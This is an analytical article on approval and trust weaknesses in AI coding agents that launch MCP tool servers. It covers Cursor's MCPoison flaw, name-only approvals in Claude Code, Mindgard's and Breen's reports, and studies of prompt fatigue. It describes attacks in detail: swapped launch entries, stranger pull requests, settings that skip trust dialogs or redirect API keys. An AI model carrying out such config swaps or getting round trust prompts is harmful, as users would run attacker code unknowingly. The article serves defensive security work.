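Suppose the web-shop team sets up an internal web page where staff can connect new tools to a shared agent. Staff enter the command that starts the tool's server, and the page's backend passes it to an MCP software kit, a library that handles the protocol. The kit runs the command, as it would for any local server, so everyone who can submit the form can run programs on the team's machine. The kit has worked as documented. The mistake is in the web page, which doesn't separately check whether the person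 submitting the form is allowed to run programs.

OX Security estimated that about 200,000 servers were affected and listed 10 CVEs, the public identifiers for individual security flaws. Each CVE refers to a flaw in a particular product, which the product's maintainer can confirm and fix. The 200,000 figure is an estimate of how many servers were exposed, not how many were broken into, so it is much weaker evidence of actual harm.

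Anthropic replied that this was expected behaviour, and the guidance for developers changed. The reply is right about the mechanism, because starting a local server means running a command, and a kit that couldn't do so would be useless for local servers. The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, dated August 2026, similarly states that the stdio transport "is not inherently vulnerable". It also describes a danger close to the one OX reported, in which a separate program starts servers for a web interface and an attacker gains control of that interface. It says such programs SHOULD run the servers in a sandbox, restrict their access to files, log every launch and require additional authorisation for dangerous commands.

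Even if a component behaves as expected, the question of who should guard against its misuse remains open. OX's ten CVEs suggest that several development teams made much the same mistake. The makers of a widely used component can sometimes prevent a common mistake with less effort than all of its users can.

### Should the official kits have a safer default?

The main argument for a change is that it would reach many applications. The Model Context Protocol project reported in July 2026 that its main kits together had close to half a billion downloads a month. Automated builds account for an unknown share of these, but a default in the kits would still affect far more applications than a page of advice, which helps only the developers who read it. Delimarsky argued similarly for SEP-1024 that, without explicit requirements, developers may unknowingly build unsafe installation flows.

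One argument for leaving command checks to developers is that a development kit receives a command as text and can't distinguish one a developer wrote from one a stranger typed into a form. Many applications that use a kit have no screen for an approval prompt, and some run with nobody present. A filter that allowed only familiar programs would accomplish little, because any practical list would include `npx`, which can run any published package. The filter would also break legitimate servers that run a team's own program, and it might lead developers to think that the commands it allowed were safe.

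These objections are strong against filters and prompts built into the kit, but weaker against a default that separates defining a server from starting it. A kit could require an application to register its launch entries in advance, and afterwards accept only their names. A visitor to the web-shop team's page could then choose `orders-db` from a list but couldn't supply a new command. Developers who need commands from users could still turn on an option whose name warns of the risk. This default wouldn't stop a developer from registering whatever the form contains, and existing applications would have to change their code. But developers would have to choose deliberately to accept users' commands, rather than allowing them by oversight.

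The charter of the Model Context Protocol project's Security Interest Group includes security defaults across the kits, ways for host applications to verify the programs they start, and whether a change to an approved server should require a new approval. The group can write and review entries in *Security Best Practices*, but it passes proposals that belong to another group, such as the maintainers of the kits, to that group. No accepted or final proposal in the project's list of 28 November 2026 has a title about renewed approval or a safer default for starting local servers. The project plans the next revision of the specification for 30 March 2027.

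## How can an approval outlive the configuration it was given for?

Suppose the web-shop team now keeps its own order-database server in the repository instead of using a published package. The launch entry in the project configuration reads:

```json
"orders-db": {
  "command": "node",
  "args": ["tools/orders-db.js", "--database", "test"]
}
```

A developer sees in the approval prompt that a server's command uses the test database, and approves the server. Two months later, a colleague who needs real sales figures changes `test` to `live`, meaning no harm. The developer downloads this edit along with forty others. If the host application asks for approval again, the developer can decide whether an agent should read real customers' orders. If it starts the server without asking, it is relying on a stale approval, one that is still in force although the configuration has changed. The agent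 can then read data that the developer never agreed to give it.

### The gap between the check and the use

Security engineers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". A program checks something and relies on the result later, when the thing may have changed. In the textbook case, a program checks whether a user may open a file, and an attacker's process replaces the file in the fraction of a second before the program opens it. With tool approvals, the check happens when the user answers a prompt, and the use happens every time the host application starts the server. That may be months later, so an attacker doesn't need good timing if the approval record has no expiry date.

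The developer in the example approved a command line, but the host application may have stored only its label, such as `orders-db`. If so, at the next launch the application finds the entry with that label in the current configuration file and runs whatever command it now contains, even if the command has changed since the approval.

The security company SentinelOne describes a 2025 flaw in the code editor Cursor as this kind of fault, and also as a flawed form of trust on first use, in which a program asks the user about something the first time it appears and relies on the answer afterwards. Trust on first use can work well, as it does in SSH, the standard program for logging in to other computers. SSH asks the user to accept a computer's key on the first connection and stores the key. If the key for that address later changes, SSH warns the user and by default refuses to connect. If SSH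 stored only the address, it would have the same weakness as a tool approval that stores only a name.

### Cursor and CVE-2025-54136

Cursor is an AI code editor made by Anysphere. When a user opened a project, Cursor scanned the project's `.cursor` folder for launch entries and asked for approval the first time it found a server. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security company Check Point, reported in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied this approval to the server's name and did not check whether the command or its arguments had changed. Check Point called the flaw MCPoison. SentinelOne says the approval was tied to the file's identity, but Check Point's account is better evidence because its researchers found and tested the flaw.

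In the web-shop project, if the developer had approved `orders-db` once, Cursor would have run any command a colleague later put under that name. Cursor ran a changed command when the user's copy of the project synced with the shared repository, and again each time the user opened the project. Restarting the computer would not have helped, because the changed entry would have stayed in the file.

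MITRE's official record, *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025), describes two ways to exploit the flaw. An attacker could have write access to the branch the user was working on, in a repository with a server the user had already approved, or could be able to write files on the user's machine. The second matters less, because someone who can write any file on a developer's machine usually has other ways to run programs there. Write access to a repository is much more common. Colleagues and contractors often have it without having accounts on each other's laptops.

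Check Point's researchers described an attacker who first adds a harmless entry and waits for the user to approve it, but an attacker could also have changed an already approved entry that the team wrote for a genuine tool.

Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. The release notes did not specifically mention the flaw, so users had no public notice that the update closed a security hole until the CVE record appeared three days later, on 1 August. The record lists version 1.2.4 and earlier as vulnerable. Check Point published its full account on 5 August.

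Charikov and colleagues tested Cursor 1.3 and found that any change to a server's configuration, even an added space, triggers a new prompt. The user has to approve or reject the changed entry before it takes effect. The Hacker News also reports that Cursor now prompts the user after every change to an entry. The colleague's edit from `test` to `live` would therefore trigger a prompt.

Neither account covers what happened to approvals given before the update. If someone had already changed an approved entry, a prompt about later changes would not reveal it unless version 1.3 discarded the old approvals. Anyone who updated from a vulnerable version had good reason to review the entries already in their projects.

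A user later worked out how the 27 February 2026 version of Cursor's command-line agent identified approved servers, and described it in a bug report on Cursor's forum about a different problem, *MCP servers passed via `session/new` don't work in ACP mode*. The identifier combined the server's name with the first 16 characters of a hash of the folder's path and the server's entry. Someone replying in the thread accepted a workaround based on this format, which suggests that the user was right.

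The user's example was a remote server, so the hashed entry contained only a web address. Changing the address would change the hash, and the old approval would no longer match. The hash also included the folder's path, so a stranger's repository in another folder could not reuse the approval by giving its server the same name. The finding is about the command-line agent, and the editor may store approvals differently.

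### Severity scores and evidence of attacks

GitHub, which issued the CVE record, rated the flaw's severity 7.2 out of 10, or "High". INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, repeats this score. The score is easy to confuse with the 8.5 that Tenable's *CVE-2025-54135, CVE-2025-54136* lists for another Cursor flaw. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed that other flaw four days before Check Point published its account of this one.

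The other flaw, CVE-2025-54135, let a message from outside lead the agent to edit the user's general configuration, and Cursor ran the new command before the user could reject the edit. This flaw did not depend on an old approval. Tenable, also a security company, says version 1.3.9 fixed it, while The Hacker News reports that version 1.3 already contained the fixes for the weaknesses Aim had found. A user who wanted to be safe from both flaws therefore needed at least 1.3.9.

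The 7.2 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a formula that combines ratings of how hard a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can do. GitHub chose the highest ratings for damage and rated the attack as simple and possible over a network. The score is not higher because GitHub judged that the attacker needs high privileges. That judgment is debatable, since write access to a shared repository is an ordinary right for a team member. A rating of low privileges, with everything else the same, would have raised the score to 8.8.

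GitHub also rated the attack as needing no user action, although the user must have approved the server once and have the project open in Cursor. Counting that as user action would lower the score from 7.2 to 6.8. People who agree on what Cursor did could still defend scores about two points apart.

There is no known attack that used the flaw, but the evidence is thin. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no exploitation on 4 August 2025, a day before Check Point published its demonstration. Tenable also says no one exploited the flaw before its disclosure, but the only reason it gives is that the researchers had reported it to Cursor privately. An attack would have looked like a routine edit to a configuration file. If the edit came through a shared repository, it should still be in the project's history, where a team can look for it.

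### Approval by name in Claude Code

In March 2026 the security tester Felix Billières, writing as Elliot Belt, found the same behaviour in Claude Code versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 and described it in *MCP Config Swap*. Claude Code stored each approval as a name in the `enabledMcpjsonServers` setting. In later sessions it started any server whose name was on the list, without checking the command, the arguments, the environment variables or, for a remote server, the address. Belt found this in the program's code and confirmed it with a test in which a changed command started without a prompt.

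Before comparing server names, Claude Code replaced every character other than a letter or digit with an underscore, so `orders-db` and `orders.db` counted as the same server. If the user had chosen to approve all of a project's servers, Claude Code did not require a matching name, so a server that a colleague added later would start without a prompt.

Belt also lists environment variables as missing from the first prompt, but writes elsewhere in the article that the user sees the full configuration. If the list is right, a user could approve a server without seeing settings that affect what it does. In the team's earlier version of `orders-db`, which used a published package, an environment variable held the database's address. A colleague could have edited the launch entry to replace that address with the live database's, and neither the first prompt nor any later check would have shown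 the developer the change.

Belt reported the behaviour to Anthropic, which closed the report as "Informative" and did not treat it as a vulnerability. According to Belt, Anthropic reasoned that anyone who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has significant trust in that project, and that a user who trusts a project also trusts its files as they change. Cursor had called very similar behaviour a vulnerability in its own advisory, which The Hacker News quotes. The Cursor flaw has a CVE and Belt's finding does not because the two companies disagree about what folder trust covers, so the difference is weak evidence of which product was safer.

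The CVE record classifies Cursor's flaw as command injection, which normally means that an attacker's text gets into a command that a program is building, but Cursor ran the command in the file as written. Belt classifies the Claude Code behaviour as insufficient verification of data authenticity, which describes both cases better. A search of vulnerability databases for that class could miss the Cursor flaw.

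Claude Code already compares what servers run or connect to for other purposes, so storing only the name was a design choice. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats a plugin's server as a duplicate if it has the same command or web address as one the user has already configured. When a user reloads plugins, Claude Code keeps the connections of plugin servers whose configuration is unchanged. It also stores sign-ins to remote servers by address, so if someone changed the address behind an approved name, the user would have to sign in again. This protects the user's existing login but doesn't prevent a connection to a new server that requires no login.

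It is unclear whether Claude Code still approves project servers by name alone or, if it has stopped, in which version it did so. Anthropic's documentation of 22 November 2026 describes the same setting and a command for resetting approvals by hand, but does not mention a new prompt after an approved entry changes. Anthropic's release notes for 14 October to 10 November 2026 don't list one, though they collapse long lists of fixes. The documentation mentions features that need version 2.1.324, which is more than 250 version numbers after the one Belt tested.

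Until this is settled, users should assume that an approval still applies after a server's configuration changes, as long as its name stays the same. After `.mcp.json` changes, they can read the file and reset the project's approvals with `claude mcp reset-project-choices`. They should do this before running `claude mcp list`, which connects to approved servers to report their status, because connecting to a local server runs the changed command.

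### What each kind of identifier detects

The table shows what would happen to the developer's approval of `orders-db` under five kinds of identifier. It assumes that the host application asks for approval again whenever the stored identifier no longer matches. In the first column of changes, the team replaces `node` with `bun`, another program that runs JavaScript. In the third, a colleague edits the server's script so that it returns customers' addresses along with their orders.

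| What the application stores | Command changes from `node` to `bun` | Argument changes from `test` to `live` | Script `tools/orders-db.js` changes | Developer switches branch in the same folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server name | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | Prompt only if the server has a different name there |
| Folder path | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt |
| Command text | Prompt | Prompt if the application stored the whole line; no prompt if it stored only the beginning | No prompt | Prompt only if the stored text no longer matches |
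| Content hash of the launch entry | Prompt | Prompt | No prompt | Prompt only if the entry differs there |
| Content hash of the entry and the script | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt | Prompt only if the entry or the script differs there |

An application that identifies a trusted project only by its folder path won't detect any of these changes, but it can prompt the developer when nothing has changed. If the developer copies the project to a second folder, the application will prompt again unless the developer has also trusted a parent folder. Under VS Code's November 2026 rule, its project servers belong in this row because they inherit folder trust.

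Comparing the command text gives the same result as comparing a hash of the entry for most of these changes, but the hash can also cover environment variables. If the team moved the choice of database from the arguments to the `env` part of the entry, a later switch from `test` to `live` would leave the command text unchanged, and only a hash that covers `env` would detect it.

Cursor's repair, a prompt after every change to a launch entry, prevents a colleague from quietly replacing the command. But the same colleague can usually edit `tools/orders-db.js`, the script that the unchanged command runs, and a hash of the entry does not detect that edit. Hashing the script as well would detect it, but not a change in a library that the script loads.

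Variables can also change a command without changing the entry. Claude Code fills them in in the command and arguments as well as in the `env` part of an entry. If the last argument were `${ORDERS_DB}`, the text in the file would be the same whether the variable contained `test` or `live`. Claude Code's listings would not show the difference, because for a project's servers they display the variable's name instead of its value. An application could compute the hash after filling in the variables, but if the entry also contained a password, the developer would get a new prompt whenever the password changed.

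None of the five identifiers contains the branch's name, so the application can detect a switch between branches only if the stored name, text or files differ. Developers may switch several times a day. If the application remembers only the latest approved hash, a developer who moves between two branches with different entries has to answer a prompt at every switch, and will probably stop reading the prompts. If it remembers both hashes, the prompts stop once the developer has approved each version, but both approvals stay in force. If the team later replaces the entry on the main branch because the old one exposed live data, a developer who returns to an old branch will start the old server again without a prompt.

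## Should a changed configuration in a trusted folder need a new approval?

After a fix in July 2025, Cursor asked for approval again when someone changed an approved launch entry. When Belt tested Claude Code in early 2026, it started the changed server without asking for approval. Anthropic replied that a user who trusts a project also trusts later changes to its files. Two other disclosures that year drew similar replies, which widened the disagreement from one bug report to what trusting a folder means.

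### Mindgard's reports to three companies

In February 2026 the security company Mindgard reported that Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI each asked the user to trust a project's folder only once. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, these command-line coding agents then loaded whatever configuration the folder contained. If a colleague changed a launch entry and the user downloaded the change, the agent ran the new command the next time the user opened the agent.

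Besides launch entries, Mindgard found nine other ways a changed project file could take effect in Claude Code without a new approval. A project can also contain hooks, which are commands that the agent runs at set moments such as the start of a session, and instruction files, whose text goes into the model's context. In Codex, a project's configuration can affect the sandbox and the rules for when the agent asks permission, so a later edit might weaken the user's protection without starting any program.

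Gemini CLI's trust dialog lists the project's tool servers, so the user can judge more than the folder's name. But the dialog appears only once and can't show a server that a colleague adds later.

Anthropic closed its report as "Informative", OpenAI as "Informational" and Google as "Won't Fix – Intended Behavior". Mindgard says the companies did not dispute what their programs did, only that it was a security flaw.

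### A pull request from a stranger

Kevin Breen of Immersive Labs, a cybersecurity training company, published a harder case on 6 August 2026. Suppose the web-shop project is public, and its maintainer trusted the folder months ago. A stranger opens a pull request that fixes a bug but also adds a new launch entry. The maintainer switches to that branch to review the fix and opens Claude Code. The command in the new entry runs before the maintainer types anything.

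Breen demonstrated this with a copy of Bootstrap, a popular toolkit for building web pages, and stressed that the weakness was not in Bootstrap. The command ran even if the user had not signed in to an Anthropic account, according to Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026). (RCE stands for remote code execution, an outsider's ability to run programs on someone else's machine.)

In the Cursor case, an attacker using the shared repository needed write access to it. Breen's attacker only needs to open a pull request, which anyone can usually do on a public project, and nobody has to merge it.

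Breen writes that no prompt appeared after the switch to the new branch. Anthropic's documentation describes a separate approval prompt for servers, but an earlier approval of all the project's servers, or one committed in the trusted folder, would have made that prompt unnecessary. Breen doesn't say which applied, so other users might have seen a prompt. Anthropic's reply called the behaviour "working as designed" and defended it by citing only folder trust, not the server prompt.

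### The companies' case

Anthropic gave the fullest statement of the companies' position in its reply to Breen. Anthropic places the security boundary at the user's decision to trust the folder. That decision covers the project's configuration and anything the user later checks out into the folder, including other branches, so the trust prompt is not meant to protect against malicious changes to a project the user already trusts. Being signed in is not a boundary either, because local servers start as part of the project's configuration whether or not the user has an account.

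The practical argument for this position is that a colleague who can edit `.mcp.json` can usually also edit the web shop's tests, build scripts and the program itself. The developer runs all of these with the same rights as a tool server. A prompt about changes to one file would not cover the others, so an attacker who knew about the prompt could use another file.

The project still needs protection from bad changes, and Anthropic told Mindgard that the team's normal process of pull requests and code review provides it. A reviewer sees a change before it reaches everyone else, so one careful review can protect twenty developers. With a prompt, each of the twenty has to make the same judgement, often knowing less about why the colleague made the change.

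OpenAI's reviewer added an argument about people's patience. If the agent asked after every change, users might grow tired of the questions and approve them without reading, a problem known as approval fatigue. The reviewer also pointed out that a developer may use several tools, each of which would ask about the same change. Google simply confirmed that the behaviour was intended. (OpenAI's and Google's reasons come from Mindgard's summaries, and Mindgard was arguing against them.)

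*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 91% used at least two and 74% at least three. Duplicate prompts would still be less common than these figures suggest, because Codex and Gemini CLI each read project launch entries from their own file, so a change to one of those files affects only one program. Duplicates would arise mainly when a team adds the same server for several agents or changes a file that several programs read, such as `.mcp.json`, which both Claude Code and VS Code use.

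### What did the user agree to?

Mindgard's first objection is that the trust dialog doesn't show users how much they are agreeing to. A developer who answers it is looking at the files as they are that day, but the dialog doesn't state that the answer also covers every future commit, including commits by people who haven't joined the project yet. Mindgard argues that if the companies intend the answer to cover future commits, they should put that in the dialog.

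Anthropic has previously accepted that the wording of this dialog is a security matter. An earlier version asked, "Do you trust the files in this folder?" but didn't make clear that a yes allowed Claude Code to execute those files without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning and issued an advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning*. The fix changed only what users knew when they agreed, and left the program's powers the same. Mindgard likewise wants to change what users know about future commits when they agree.

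Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that the newer dialog starts by asking whether the user created the project. This fits Anthropic's position better than the old question did, because it concerns where the project comes from and not the files it contains today. But *TrustFall* also reports that the dialog once warned about tool servers in a copied repository and let the user opt out of them, and that Anthropic removed this warning in version 2.1. Users now have less reason to realise that their answer affects which programs start.

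Mindgard's second objection is that contributors change. If a developer trusts a folder in January, that decision also covers changes made by a contractor who joins in July or a thief who steals a colleague's access token in March. For the contractor, the companies can fairly answer that trusting a team's project normally includes trusting the team to choose its members, and developers don't expect to be consulted about each new colleague. That answer is weaker for the thief, whom the team did not choose. It fails for the stranger in Breen's case, because the team has not yet admitted the stranger and the maintainer opened the branch to find out whether the stranger's work deserved trust.

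Breen accepts that Anthropic applied its own rules correctly but argues that the rules are wrong, because trusting a repository is a different decision from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. That seems right. A single dialog could cover both decisions, but only if users could tell from its text that they were agreeing to both, and few maintainers of public projects would knowingly agree to trust every proposed branch.

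### Can code review protect the project?

The argument from code review holds only if reviewers notice dangerous configuration changes, and Mindgard doubts that they do. In a pull request that touches forty files, a reviewer can easily miss one changed word in a launch entry and may not know that the entry starts a program.

Developers' accounts give this some support. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of respondents found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce. These questions were about agent-written code, and the survey did not test whether anyone would miss a changed launch entry. But reviewers who lack time for program code probably do not give configuration files more attention.

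A team can improve this with little effort by requiring a second reviewer for any pull request that modifies `.mcp.json`, or by having its build server flag such changes. Either step would help make Anthropic's argument true for merged changes.

No such rule helps in Breen's case, because the maintainer has to look at the branch to judge it, and opening Claude Code on the branch runs the command before the review is done. A maintainer can avoid this by reading the changed files on the code-hosting site first, but many developers switch to a branch because they want to examine it with their usual tools.

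### The comparison with build scripts

Developers don't expect a prompt when a colleague edits a build script in a trusted project. If the web-shop developer downloads the latest changes and runs the tests, any code a colleague added to the tests runs with the developer's rights. A determined attacker with write access could therefore avoid a new prompt about launch entries by changing a test. This is the best reason to expect only modest benefits from the prompt.

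A build script, however, runs when someone asks for it, so a developer can read a branch's tests before running them. The agent normally needs call approval to run them, unless a standing rule or a permission mode already allows the command. A launch entry instead takes effect when the developer opens the agent, which many people now do to read code.

| Change in a trusted project | Has anyone reviewed it? | What makes the code run |
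|---|---|---|
| Build script, merged | Usually | The developer or the agent runs the build |
| Build script, in a pull request under review | No | The developer or the agent runs the build |
| Launch entry, merged | Usually | The developer opens the agent |
| Launch entry, in a pull request under review | No | The developer opens the agent |

The last row has neither safeguard, because no colleague has checked the change and the developer has not asked for anything to run. Git, the version-control program, is stricter in a similar situation. It can run hook scripts automatically at certain points, but it doesn't install a repository's hooks when someone copies the repository, so a stranger's hooks don't start running by themselves.

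Mindgard prefers a comparison with build servers, which also run a project's code automatically. GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds, may hold back a run from an outsider's pull request until a maintainer approves it. GitHub also warns maintainers to look closely at changes to the files that define the builds. The rule Mindgard quotes is about pull requests from outside, so it is a good precedent for Breen's case, in which the code comes from an outsider and nobody has accepted it. It is a weaker precedent for Mindgard's own reports, which mostly concern changes already in the shared repository.

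### Why both sides cite VS Code

Anthropic told Breen that Claude Code uses the same model as VS Code's Workspace Trust, in which newly downloaded content does not trigger another trust prompt. But Mindgard quoted Microsoft documentation stating that users had to confirm their trust in a tool server after its configuration changed.

Anthropic was describing the editor's folder trust, while Mindgard was describing its separate server confirmation, as Microsoft documented it in June 2026. The dispute is about starting a changed tool server, so the server confirmation was the closer comparison, but Anthropic's reply left it out.

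By November, Microsoft no longer required that confirmation for a project's servers. Mindgard's claim that VS Code already ships the fix is therefore out of date for the servers in dispute, and Anthropic's comparison is now more accurate than it was in August. Neither version of VS Code settles whether a changed configuration should need a new approval. A competitor's design can show that a prompt is practical, or that a company can manage without one, but Microsoft's choice is not evidence that users are safe.

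Cursor is better evidence on whether asking again is practical. Its repaired version of July 2025 asked for new approval after every change to a configuration entry, although later versions may behave differently. That version shows that a company can build such a prompt, but not that users would keep reading it.

### Do people read approval prompts?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported earlier in 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. The articles don't explain the difference, so it may not reflect a trend. A high acceptance rate also doesn't prove that people aren't reading the prompts, since most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless.

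For an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did nothing harmful. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check, which uses a language model to judge each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

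Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers on their own machines. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Even if real developers refused twice as many commands, they would still approve most of the dangerous ones.

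Many users no longer answer each permission prompt. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have either used the mode that skips these prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode. Users seem to approve actions automatically more often as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the share was over 40% after about 750 sessions.

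Wu and colleagues note that the same study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may now watch the work and step in instead of approving each step. But watching does not help with a changed launch entry, because the command runs at the start of the session, before the agent has done anything the user could watch.

Surveys give a more favourable picture than Anthropic's experiment. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. In overlapping answers, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, a fifth said they approved by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the first figure is probably too high and the last too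 low. One participant said that clicking every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not statistically significant. Among developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. That difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness causes carelessness, but it suggests that warnings and training alone are unlikely to solve the problem.

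These results agree with research from before coding agents. Salerno and colleagues cite studies of Android phones in which people paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. Studies of browser warnings found that a warning's design affected how people responded, and that people paid less attention to warnings they saw repeatedly, an effect called habituation. This earlier research supports OpenAI's concern about fatigue. It also suggests that a prompt's frequency and content both matter, so findings about one kind of prompt may not apply to another.

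### Rare prompts and frequent prompts

Mindgard responds to the argument from fatigue that project configuration rarely changes once a team has set it up, so most users would see no prompt about it in an ordinary week. Mindgard offers no measurements, but even a generous estimate of the extra prompts adds very little to the number developers already face. If a developer works on five projects and each changes its launch entries once a month, the developer would answer about sixty extra prompts a year. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions every day from ordinary permission prompts.

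The objection has more force for developers who often switch between branches with different entries.

People may pay more attention to a prompt if it is rare. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 63.6% said they look harder at an unexpected request, and a prompt about a server that has worked quietly for months is likely to be unexpected. Anthropic also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval but only 3% of permission requests, so people do engage with some dialogs. But they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, which takes less expertise than recognising a dangerous command, so we can't use the 39% to estimate how many malicious changes they would catch.

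The experiment with paid testers is more discouraging, because about 83% approved the dangerous command even early in a session, when they had answered few prompts. Fatigue explains, at most, why the share who did not approve it later fell from 17% to 5%. Something else explains why that share was so low at the start, perhaps unfamiliar commands or a habit of approving prompts in other software. Making prompts rare would remove the fatigue but not these other causes.

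What the prompt shows may matter as much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new text) were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without close review, though they may just have been more careful people. Still, a prompt that shows `test` changing to `live` and names the colleague who made the change gives the developer a more specific question to answer than a bare command line does.

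A low detection rate can also be more useful in a team than for one person. If ten developers each have a 17% chance of recognising a malicious change and decide independently, the chance that at least one recognises it is about 84%. If each has a 5% chance, it is about 40%. These figures are only an illustration, because real colleagues copy each other's judgements. Developers who approved the change earlier would also have already run it, but one refusal and a message to the team could limit an attack that might otherwise go unnoticed for months.

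Companies that make the fatigue argument also treat a single answer to the folder dialog as meaningful consent to everything that follows, and the two positions are hard to reconcile. Treating the answer as consent is plausible only if people give real thought to a rare and important question, and such people would probably give some thought to a rare question about a changed command as well. If people don't give the folder dialog real thought, their answer is too weak to justify running whatever arrives in the folder for years afterwards.

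Anthropic applies a stricter standard when it evaluates its automatic check of an agent's actions. The check sometimes allows a dangerous action because the user approved something similar earlier, and Anthropic counts this as a mistake because "one approval isn't a pattern". The reasoning that one approval shouldn't extend to later, different actions applies naturally to a changed launch entry, though the rules need not be identical because folder trust concerns a project's contributors rather than an agent's actions.

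On balance, there is a good case for requiring a new approval when a change affects a command that starts automatically, and the case is strongest when the change comes from a branch that nobody has accepted into the project. Most developers would probably see a few extra prompts a month. The benefit is limited, because some users will click through the prompts, as Breen admits, and an attacker who can get changes merged has other ways to attack. A company that runs tool servers in a sandbox would also have less need for the prompt. These limits are reasons not to rely on the prompt alone, but they don't justify starting a changed command without asking.

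### Have the companies changed their positions?

By late November 2026, none of the three companies appears to have announced a new approval step for changed project configuration, although their products did change in related ways.

On 14 August Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans, so many users now see far fewer permission prompts. This weakens the argument from fatigue, because a question about a changed launch entry would no longer appear among dozens of routine ones. The automatic check does not replace that question, because Anthropic describes it as a check on tool calls, and a server starts before any tool call. By default the check also treats the repository the user is working in as trusted.

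Claude Code's November release notes show that Anthropic is willing to react to changed files elsewhere. A user who starts sessions with the command `claude remote-control` can now give it a settings file that applies to all of them. If that file changes, no new session starts until the user restarts the command. A folder added to a session with `--add-dir` can now register plugin sources only after the user accepts a trust dialog for that folder. Neither change affects a launch entry in a project the user already trusts.

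The blog post *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (2026) describes a 7 August release in which OpenAI prevented the use of credentials in repositories the user has not trusted. This protects people who open an unfamiliar project, but Mindgard's report was about projects that users had trusted long before. According to Mindgard, Codex already computes a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI would mainly need to compare it with the fingerprint from the time of approval.

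Microsoft moved closer to the three companies' position when it let project servers inherit folder trust. That leaves Cursor's July 2025 fix as the clearest precedent for requiring a new approval when a configuration changes.

For now, users have to check configuration changes themselves. Breen advises developers to treat `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder as executable code and to review changes to them before switching branches. A maintainer can read those files on the code-hosting site, or check out a stranger's pull request into a new folder that has no trusted parent. Claude Code records folder trust by path, so it will show the trust dialog again there, and the maintainer can read the branch in a plain text viewer before answering.

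## How can a tool start without the user's informed approval?

In Breen's case, the maintainer had at least trusted the folder once, months before the stranger's command ran. Researchers have also found agents that ran a project's code before the user had answered any prompt, and agents whose dialogs left out what would start if the user approved. In other cases, approval came from the project's own files or from the agent, or nobody was there to approve. The makers fixed some of these flaws and described others as intended behaviour.

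### Code that ran before the prompt

A trust dialog protects the user only if the application does nothing risky before the user answers it. This is difficult for coding agents because they read settings, look for tools, check the state of the repository and contact the model's provider at startup. The project's files can influence each of these steps.

Until version 1.0.111, Claude Code could run a project's code before the user accepted the startup dialog, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). Adversa AI traces this to tool servers that the project's own settings had enabled. If a developer copied the code for a stranger's web shop and started Claude Code there, the stranger's server would already be running by the time the developer could answer no. Anthropic's fix delays the servers until after the dialog.

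Delaying the servers doesn't help if another startup step can run the project's code. Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages, can load plugins from a project. On machines with Yarn 3.0 or later, versions of Claude Code before 1.0.39 could run such a plugin before the user accepted the dialog, without involving a tool server, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025).

A project could also expose the user's API key before the dialog, without running anything. A setting in a project file could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Those requests contain the key, and Claude Code sent them before the user had confirmed anything, so the key could go to an attacker. Anthropic fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, in version 2.0.65.

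OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes how a project could stop Claude Code from showing its trust dialog. A settings file committed to the repository could select `bypassPermissions`, a mode that skips Claude Code's permission prompts. Until version 2.1.53, Claude Code read this setting before deciding whether to show the dialog, and skipped the dialog if the mode was on. The agent then started normally, and the user had no sign that the dialog had been skipped.

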